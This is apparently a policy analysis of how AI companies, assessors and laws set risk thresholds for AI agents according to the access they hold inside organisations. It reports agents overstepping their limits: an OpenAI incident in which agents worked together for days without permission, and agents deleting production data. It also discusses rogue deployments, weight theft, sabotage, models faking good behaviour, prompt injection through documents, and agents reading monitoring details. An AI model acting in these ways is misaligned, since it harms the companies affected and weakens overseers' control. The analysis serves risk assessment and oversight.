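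Stealing the weights is also a harm that needs only one success. Once a copy is on somebody else's computers, the company can't get it back by shutting down its agents. The agent may need a lot of skill to obtain the weights, but it doesn't need to keep running inside the company for weeks. Corrupting training data is an intermediate case, because the agent can stop as soon as it has changed the data, but the change has to go unnoticed until the company trains a model on it.

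The higher threshold also depends on the company. If nobody investigates an unusual cloud computing bill, an agent may not need much stealth to keep a deployment going. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An assessor should therefore write down the response that a threshold assumes, such as "staff investigate within a day and can stop every agent within an hour", and check that the company can do it.

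METR expected that within months agents would be able to sustain more robust rogue deployments. Since then, agents at OpenAI have worked together for days without permission, in a July incident that METR investigated, and GPT-6.2 Astra has solved AISI's hardened network in every run. Together, these events make the spring result a poor basis for assuming that today's agents could not outlast a determined investigation, although neither event shows that they could.

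METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by early December. Until one does, it is reasonable to assume the strongest agents can start a small rogue deployment wherever their permissions allow it, and to treat whether they can sustain one as unknown.

### What the companies could hold back

METR was unusually open about the exercise's limits. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR regards as an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

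Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

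METR stands by its conclusions, and none of this gives a strong reason to think they are wrong. The lack of detail is a bigger problem for someone setting a threshold for one company. They need to know which of the four companies gives its agents the widest permissions and which would take longest to stop a rogue deployment, and a general finding about all four doesn't show either.

Arrangements for outside review have varied since. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a review that METR published in November, Anthropic gave much wider access to non-public data. Anthropic could still redact that data, but METR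 could disclose any redactions.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes going further, with independent assessors who have employee-like access and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would examine agents' permissions, security controls, monitoring and the model's alignment. Frequent reports would help outsiders keep up with changes in agents' permissions.

### Anthropic's own risk reports

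Anthropic has published a series of assessments of the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of this kind.

Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview described the danger as a model with "powerful affordances within an organization" using them to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had already treated a persistent rogue deployment inside the company as a separate route to catastrophe.

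By August the rating had risen from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

These ratings are consistent with METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment. Anthropic was estimating the risk of catastrophe, and a small deployment that staff find within days would probably not cause one. But if agents became able to keep large deployments running, a rating that relied on early discovery would no longer hold.

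The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to secretly undermine the company's oversight. The report covers models up to 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and Model 2. If the claim is correct, at least one of the abilities that METR found lacking in the spring was still weak in much newer models.

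Anthropic also separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. In the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument about reversible threats is that a model would have to work towards the harm so often that Anthropic would catch it at least once. In an invented example, a 10% chance of catching each attempt would give Anthropic about an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But if a single attempt were enough to copy the weights, Anthropic would have only a 10% chance of stopping the theft. Irreversible harms therefore require much stronger barriers to the first success, such as the two-person approval.

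thezvi accepts that strong covert capabilities are probably absent for now, but is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out, or that the harm would be limited if Model 2 did so. thezvi also objects that the main threat model covers deliberate harm and leaves out honest mistakes and careless work. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the rating as a general guide to internal agents, since the database deletions at other companies involved no plan to do harm. Delaney and colleagues leave such failures out of their guide too, while calling them important. A company needs a separate assessment for accidents, in which a model's inability to hide is little comfort.

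METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings more often than with its reasoning. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it thought several supporting claims were weak, and that the model's awareness of being tested might have made the alignment assessment less likely to detect misalignment. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

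Nobody can have that reassurance about a model that hasn't been released. Model 2 is more capable than Opus 4.6 and is used only internally, so Anthropic has to make the case for it with less evidence from outside the company.

METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about the risk that agents will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August edition that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor with extensive access can therefore agree with a company about the danger but disagree about whether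 its models have crossed a threshold.

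## How safety frameworks and laws treat access

In its safety framework, OpenAI mostly considers an agent's access after a model has reached a threshold, when limiting access is one way to keep the model safe. Anthropic makes access part of one of its thresholds. An agent with wide permissions but modest skill could therefore trigger requirements under Anthropic's framework but not under OpenAI's.

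### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

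Both levels describe an outsider that has to break into its target. An agent that already administers the target needs neither ability. However, before OpenAI deploys a High model internally at large scale, it must have protections in case the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's reason is that a model skilled at hacking might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring.

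That makes sense for a harm that begins with an escape, like the July incident. It would miss a model that is poor at hacking but works with a senior engineer's permissions.

OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds are about work inside the company. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, so this threshold measures what people and the model achieve together. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this from either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

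The High threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework itself requires only security controls, not protection against misalignment in internal use. This is odd, because a model at that level would be helping researchers throughout the company. For cybersecurity, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as only "probably" required.

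OpenAI has no threshold for sabotage. It treats a model's ability and tendency to undermine safeguards as a "research category", which means it is still working out how to measure the risk. If a model already rated High or Critical in another field behaves this way, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would still hold.

Under its framework, OpenAI can argue that a deployment is safe because the model's permissions and the system's design leave it no way to cause the harm. Narrow access can therefore help OpenAI justify using a strong model, but wide access cannot make a weak model meet a threshold. The framework also covers major agents that OpenAI uses only internally and significant changes to how it deploys an existing model, so new permissions could prompt a new assessment, but against the same thresholds.

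Another rule makes it harder for the framework to cover harms that depend mainly on access. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. An administrator could already delete a company's data in 2021, so an agent that does the same with ordinary rights would count as net new only if it made the harm larger or cheaper, or let different people cause it.

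### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets "capability or usage" thresholds. One, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

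Moderate skill is enough here because the system already has a powerful position. A model could cross this threshold without changing if staff relied on it more or gave it more access. Anthropic could bring the system back below the threshold by withdrawing that access. In the policy, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to agents used extensively inside major AI companies, and perhaps later to agents in government.

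"Extensive" and "moderate" have no defined measure, so two careful assessors could agree on every permission an agent holds and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

Crossing this threshold mainly commits Anthropic to describing its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The company expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee that it will.

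Anthropic will treat the policy's threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The company would then keep logs of all critical AI development and analyse them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It would also carry out ambitious security projects and have an outside expert review its Risk Reports.

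Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a Claude model could become very good at breaking into companies without crossing one. That skill could still count towards the risk of sabotage.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, also describes possible safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" where a model might significantly undermine human control.

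| Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers | How it treats position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | A model's ability to scale up attacks | Security controls; misuse safeguards for release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Assumes an outsider, but mentions internal deployment |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | A model's ability to attack hardened systems alone | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Assumes an outsider; the halt applies whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
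| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The model's help to OpenAI's researchers | Security controls | Assumes internal use, but ignores permissions |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | The model's ability to automate AI research, or the resulting pace | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Assumes internal use, but ignores permissions |
| Anthropic, high-stakes settings | Whether a system could plausibly commit serious sabotage from where it works | Disclosure in Risk Reports | Depends on access and on how far people rely on the system |
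| Anthropic, automated research | Whether models could replace its researchers, or have doubled the pace of progress | Logging, security projects, alignment assessments and outside review | Assumes internal use, but ignores permissions |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (as of 2025) | Whether a model has substantially accelerated AI progress | – | Ignores permissions; safeguards elsewhere in the framework cover high-stakes internal deployment |

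### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI introduced its current thresholds in April 2025. It had previously treated self-improvement, long periods of independent work and self-replication as a single category called "model autonomy". It gave self-improvement its own category because that risk was distinct and needed different tests. The other two became research categories because OpenAI thought its account of how they would cause severe harm was not yet mature. Both abilities would be very important to an agent trying to keep a rogue deployment running.

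In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities under the framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to stop development at the Critical level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. The company introduced stricter controls and paused only the Astra work that did not meet them. It did not say in its August posts whether these controls were the standard that the framework requires at the Critical level.

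OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident and Astra's results as the company's reasons for going beyond its existing framework. It said the revised framework should better reflect "the environments in which [future models] operate". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way.

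Some new rules depend on both a model's capability and its access. If a model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all its evaluations and reinforcement learning (training through rewards). For Astra, OpenAI extended the rule to every use with tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

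In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The new framework does not seem to have appeared by early December.

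Anthropic changed its policy more often. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. In May 2025, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

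In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends much more protection against insiders once AI can automate research. Even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should then get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to follow it alone.

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praised the new Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

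The policy's rules on internal models are more precise than its sabotage threshold. A Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic decides could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between regular reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision.

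The minimum rule and OpenAI's requirement for "large-scale internal deployment" both depend on the scale of use. Scale is a poor substitute for access, because a thousand agents that can only read public papers may be much less dangerous than one agent that can change how the next model learns.

### What the laws require

Most risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but some jurisdictions have begun to require it by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Delaney and colleagues, the framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must review their safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable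 schedule.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same wording on internal use as California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while those in California have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Neither state sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer must describe its plan and follow it, but a weak plan could satisfy that requirement. The word "extensively" creates the same problem as "large-scale" in the companies' frameworks, because a single agent with access to the weights might not count as extensive use.

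Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) lists SB 315 among the laws and proposals that mention loss of control. An audit could be more useful than another published plan if the auditor compares agents' actual permissions with those the company has described.

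The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development and use of their most capable general-purpose models. It does not state whether "use" includes a developer's own use. The code of practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply, defines the term to include a signatory's own use.

| Law or code | Duties relevant to internal use | When it applies |
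|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Explain how the developer manages internal risks; review safeguards before extensive internal use; report regularly | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly identical wording to California's | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits, which could cover internal use | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Assess models' ability to automate AI research; protect against models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage; tell the EU's AI Office how the company has used a model, including to build, oversee or test other models | To signatories only; the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |

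The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to report an agent's position, because they have to say what work their models do. But the AI Office could learn that a model helps to test other models without learning whether that model can also alter the results.

### A proposal for reporting on internal use

These laws let developers decide most of what goes into a report. Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard that would satisfy the California and New York laws and the EU code, and in places go beyond all three.

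Delaney and colleagues consider two threats, an AI system that acts harmfully on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or alters a model. Either could lead to sabotage of AI research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, or the theft of a model's weights. The developer would report on the means, motive and opportunity for each threat, a division Delaney and colleagues took from METR.

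| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acts on its own | Tests of AI research, hacking, persuasion and covert reasoning; the share of the company's real engineering tasks that it can do | Tests that offer an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave; cheating in training; incidents in daily use | The agent's jobs and permissions; monitoring; attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards |
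| A person inside misuses a model | How much more the internal model helps than public ones do | Staff vetting and security violations | How many people have each level of access; logs and other controls |

The developer would use this evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that the internal use is acceptably safe. The safety case would have to include the strongest counterarguments and explain any missing evidence. It would need to show only that internal use posed no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems. That could be hard to show for an agent with wide permissions, because members of the public using a similar model have no comparable access to the company.

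Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause serious harm to weaken as models improve. Arguments that a model has limited opportunity to cause harm are strongest when testers regularly try to break the controls. In the long run, they think developers will have to rely more on evidence about motive, even though models sometimes fake good behaviour. They want all three kinds of evidence so that the case still holds if one part fails.

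Developers would update their safety case within 14 days if a change undermined it. They would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

The proposal is less clear about an old model that gains new access. Delaney and colleagues include "expanded access" in their definition of internal use. But their test for whether a system needs a report gives only three examples: a more capable model, a model with fewer safety features, and a model trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. They also say adding a single new tool would not by itself bring an already assessed system into scope.

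That exemption saves work for a tool like a calculator, but a tool that lets an agent approve changes to the code that trains new models may matter more than a new model would. A better test would be whether a new tool or permission lets the agent skip a step that would otherwise require skill.

### The dispute over internal use

The main argument for regulating internal use is that a threshold tied to release applies too late, or never, to the agents with the most access. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that the kinds of misalignment it considered most relevant were less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through use inside the company.

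Regular reports may also come too late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a developer that reports every 90 days could start using a model internally, finish testing it and announce it between two reports. A regulator would have had a report four weeks before the announcement under Delaney and colleagues' 14-day rule. The public would have had an analysis only about 12 days before it under Anthropic's 30-day rule, even if Anthropic had recognised the risk on the first day.

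Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes much stronger duties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to research new capabilities.

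Such a wait would directly restrict an agent's position, since the company could have the model but not yet use it to develop its successor. It could also greatly slow research if each model makes researchers much faster. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

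The best evidence on cost and delays comes from OpenAI's response to the July incident. OpenAI says the response brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold and a significant number of research jobs had not resumed. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

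These substantial costs came from rebuilding research systems after a break-in, not from writing a report. Some of the work might have cost less if OpenAI had done it before July. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of strong controls, but they give little reason to oppose requiring companies to tell a regulator which controls they have.

A harder objection to reporting is that describing who can access the weights, what the monitors look for and how staff respond would help a thief or a malicious employee. Delaney and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers send regulators the material on human insiders in a confidential annex. They think the material on AI misbehaviour is better suited to a public summary.

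But an AI agent might read the report too. Delaney and colleagues mention this possibility when they discuss what to redact from public summaries, and it also applies inside the company. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. An agent using one of those employees' logins may be able to open a detailed account of how the company monitors it. Agents in early 2026 were poor at judging which strategies would get past Anthropic's oversight, and such a document could partly make up for that weakness.

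The risk is a good reason to keep the most sensitive details from agents and out of public reports, but not a strong one for exempting internal use from the law, because a regulator can receive the details in confidence. The public could still learn what kinds of systems a company's agents can change, whether a second person must approve those changes, and when someone independent last checked.

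## Setting a threshold for a given position

A company whose agents work in many positions can account for their access in four ways. It can apply one capability threshold to every model, based on the agent with the most access, or set a separate threshold for each position. It can also limit what agents may access, whatever their capability, or limit the harm it expects from them, estimated from both their capability and their position.

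### One threshold for every position

With a single threshold, the company works out how capable a model must be to cause a given harm from the most powerful position available, and applies that threshold to every position. The company doesn't have to track which agent holds which access token, and the threshold stays valid when an agent's access grows.

An AI administrator that can delete data without approval can cause serious harm using only the skills its job requires. A capability threshold based on that agent would cover nearly every model that can use a cloud service, including one that only summarises meeting notes. Staff would waste effort on harmless agents and would not learn which ones to worry about.

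A single threshold works better where even the most privileged agent would need rare skill to cause serious harm. For example, an AI company that requires two people to approve access to its weights could test whether a model can get around that rule from a senior researcher's account. A model that fails this test should also fail from positions with less access, provided the company monitors those positions at least as closely.

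### A threshold for each position

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the same capability can pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable risk in another, depending on safeguards and current threats. Setting a separate threshold for each position allows for this. A model too weak to break into a company might be acceptable as a public chatbot but not if it has an employee's login.

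The approach depends on knowing what each agent can reach. PocketOS would have put its agent in the wrong category, because the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, according to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*.

A company also has a reason to describe an agent's access as narrow, because doing so could let it use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. The embedded assessors that GovAI proposes could check the description, but most businesses that use agents have no such assessors.

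Setting a separate threshold for each position and harm also requires more evidence than anyone has published. A company with five positions and four harms would need 20 thresholds, and the best public tests mostly concern outsiders. Grouping agents by the highest level of access they hold or could gain would keep the number manageable.

### A cap on access

A company could instead decide that no agent may delete backups, however capable or trustworthy it seems. This protects against mistakes as well as deliberate harm. Stix and colleagues favour limits of this kind partly because they expect some harmful malfunctions even if researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

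Capability thresholds are poorly suited to harm done by mistake, because they are based on what a model can do when it tries. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) notes that the US government's definition of insider risk already covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and argues that the same should apply to AI models.

When the harmful action is no harder than the agent's ordinary work, a cap may be the only workable choice. The company still has to test whether the model could bypass the barrier that enforces the cap, or persuade an employee to lift the cap.

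### A limit on expected harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

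Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer could turn such a limit into a capability threshold. It would first set the limit, then model the ways in which a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. An agent's position belongs in the model of how harm happens. The formula that Anterola and colleagues use for expected harm can be extended to include access:

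$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}}(c, a) \times h(a)$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts or harmful accidents in a year, $c$ is the model's capability, $a$ is its access, and $h$ is the damage from each success. More access can raise both the chance of success and the damage. To stay within the same limit, a model with more access must be less capable, attempt harm or cause accidents less often, or have less to destroy.

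This approach puts different harms on one scale and commits a company to a limit before it sees the results. Without that commitment, a company that wants to release a model can decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks well. For agents inside companies, there is no good figure for $N$. A company may also produce a low estimate to stay under its own limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate assessors separate parts of the calculation, which would make the total harder to manipulate.

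Choosing the limit is also a value judgement, and there is little agreement among other industries on where to set it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a yearly chance of one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept only one in 100 billion. The activities are different, but the limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI company could cite precedent for very different limits.

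An average also doesn't distinguish a small chance of catastrophe from a certain but much smaller loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million. Regulators usually avoid this problem by setting several limits, with a lower permitted probability for each larger harm. A company could do the same for its agents, accepting an hour's outage once a year but the permanent loss of its records far less often.

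For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a number that reflects how exposed the world is to the model. The number is highest when anyone can download the model and lowest when only its developer uses it. They concluded that, as of June 2026, the most advanced models were clearly within their acceptable range only when used internally.

That conclusion applies to the risk that people misuse a model against others. The risk an agent poses to the company running it tends to be higher for internal agents, because they often have the most access. A developer that considered only misuse could therefore judge a model safest where it could do the developer the most damage.

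Anterola and colleagues estimate that keeping the extra harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Their dollar figures are illustrative, because the estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage they start from ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and most of the other inputs are their own assumptions.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds, because test results are less uncertain than risk estimates. For agents, it makes sense to derive a capability threshold for each level of access and to cap access wherever no threshold could separate a useful model from a dangerous one. A company that doesn't know what its agents can reach should use the single threshold until it finds out.

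### One model at three levels of access

Claude Opus 4.6 is a convenient example because there is some evidence about it at every level. Suppose the harm is the destruction of one company's production data and backups, and the company will accept at most a 5% chance that the model would succeed if it tried.

For the outsider, the best evidence is that the model never completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in ten runs. For the ordinary account, *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) found that Opus 4.6 became administrator in 97.5% of runs on machines with a planted weakness. For the administrator, the evidence is the PocketOS deletion.

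| Level of access | Measured or observed | Assumed | Chance of success | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 of 10 runs, so a true rate of up to about 31% | A first foothold 20% of the time; deleting data is as hard as stealing it | Up to about 6% | Too close to call |
| Ordinary account, one server within reach | 97.5% where a weakness exists | One server in five has a weakness; control of it gives access to the data and backups | About 20% | Over the limit |
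| Ordinary account, ten servers within reach | The same | The same, with weaknesses independent of one another | About 89% | Far over the limit |
| Administrator rights | One real deletion, with a single call | Nobody has to approve the deletion | Close to 100% | No useful model would pass |

The outsider's result depends heavily on the model's chance of gaining a foothold, which is an invented number. If that chance were only 10%, the model's chance of success would be at most about 3%, and the company could accept it. AISI's range had no defenders, so the estimate is too high for a well-guarded company. It might be too low if the computing budget were larger.

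More runs would also help. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate on this range as below 5%, but establishing that would take about 60 failures in a row, not ten.

The judgement would be different if the harm were destroying any company's data. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real organisations during a test in January 2026, so an attacker with no particular target may already be over the threshold.

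With an ordinary account, the result depends mainly on how well the company maintains its servers and how many of them the agent can reach. The model's skill hardly matters, because it nearly always succeeds where there is a familiar weakness. To keep the agent's chance of success below 5%, the company could have such a weakness on no more than about one server in 20 if the agent can reach one server, and about one in 190 if it can reach ten.

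One incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but deleting data is ordinary work for an agent with administrator rights, so the company would learn little from a test. The company needs to change the agent's access or protect the data in some other way.

If the harm is permanent data loss, the administrator may not be able to cause it, because somebody may recover the data, as Railway did for PocketOS. Victims don't always get their data back, though. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

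Suppose another firm holds a copy of the data that only it can delete. The administrator is then an outsider at that firm, although it can use the customer's records and identity. Any judgment about whether it could destroy every copy then has to rely on the top row of the table, where the evidence is weakest.

The level of access makes much less difference with a stronger model. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardened range imply a true success rate of at least 74%. With the same assumed 20% chance of a foothold, it would succeed from outside about 15% to 20% of the time. This company would therefore need safeguards against that model at every level of access. Separate thresholds matter most for the weaker, cheaper models that many businesses will keep using.

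### Stolen access and uneven skills

The example treats outsiders and insiders as separate, but an outsider who steals an administrator's login has an administrator's access. If an attacker could steal such a login in more than one attempt in 20, the company would exceed its 5% limit even if the attacker had little other skill. An assessor therefore has to estimate how likely an outsider is to reach each level of access, by theft or otherwise, and how long the company would take to notice the theft and revoke the login.

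Gekker and colleagues warn that somebody who can influence an AI agent gains a skilled actor already inside the target. The attacker may not need to steal a login, and might instead put instructions in a document that the agent will read. The agent would supply the access and most of the skill, and the attacker would only have to mislead it. An assessment should therefore cover everyone who can send the agent text or add to what it reads, including strangers who can email it.

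Another objection is that capability isn't a single scale, so no single level can mark the danger. Anterola and colleagues note that one outside analysis put Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. Its lead in finding flaws was less clear. They propose separate thresholds for finding and exploiting flaws and for carrying out a whole attack.

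How models rank can even depend on the position. The small model that Normann and colleagues trained nearly matched Opus 4.6 at becoming administrator, but would probably fall far behind on a whole company network.

This objection applies more to a single overall score than to thresholds in general. A company can test for the specific ability an agent would need to cause serious harm with its current access. An outsider would need to be able to complete a long attack. An agent with an ordinary account would mainly need to be able to raise its access, and one with administrator rights may need only the ability to deceive a reviewer.

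Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum standard under which a model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of completing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a statistical interval for that rate is above zero. With the interval they chose, a single success always meets this standard, however many runs fail. One success proves that the model can finish, so it may be a sensible warning sign for an outsider. But a company that wants evidence of reliable success has to set its threshold above zero.

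### Safeguards and the work they cost

Backups and second approvals can raise the capability an insider needs to cause serious harm, sometimes above what an agent with less access would need elsewhere. For example, an AI administrator that needs an independent person's approval for each deletion may be safer than an AI with an ordinary account at a company with neglected servers. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to which threshold applies.

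A second approval has to be very reliable to offset the risk of giving an agent administrator rights. In the example, the reviewer would have to refuse 95% of dangerous requests to keep the agent's chance of success at 5%. Even then, an agent that could make 14 independent requests would have a more than 50% chance of getting one approved. The company should suspend the agent after the first dangerous request, and test the reviewer with realistic requests mixed into ordinary work.

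Strict limits can also prevent an agent from finishing a legitimate task that needs a permission it lacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a system that grants permissions according to the task. Before the experiments, the system's designers decided that it would be fit for businesses only if, on average across the types of permission, it withheld needed access less than 10% of the time and at least 90% of the access it granted was correct.

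A 10% error rate could still be very annoying for employees. If the system wrongly withheld one in ten needed permissions at random, and each task needed five, about 41% of tasks would be missing at least one. Employees might respond by giving the agent their own logins, which would leave the company worse off than a looser limit would.

The system reduces this problem by requiring more confidence for riskier permissions. Under its designers' recommended setting, it grants the riskiest of 15 permissions only when it is at least 80% confident that the task needs them, but grants the least risky at 40%. A company could apply the same idea without using AI to decide permissions, by letting agents read most files freely while restricting deletion.

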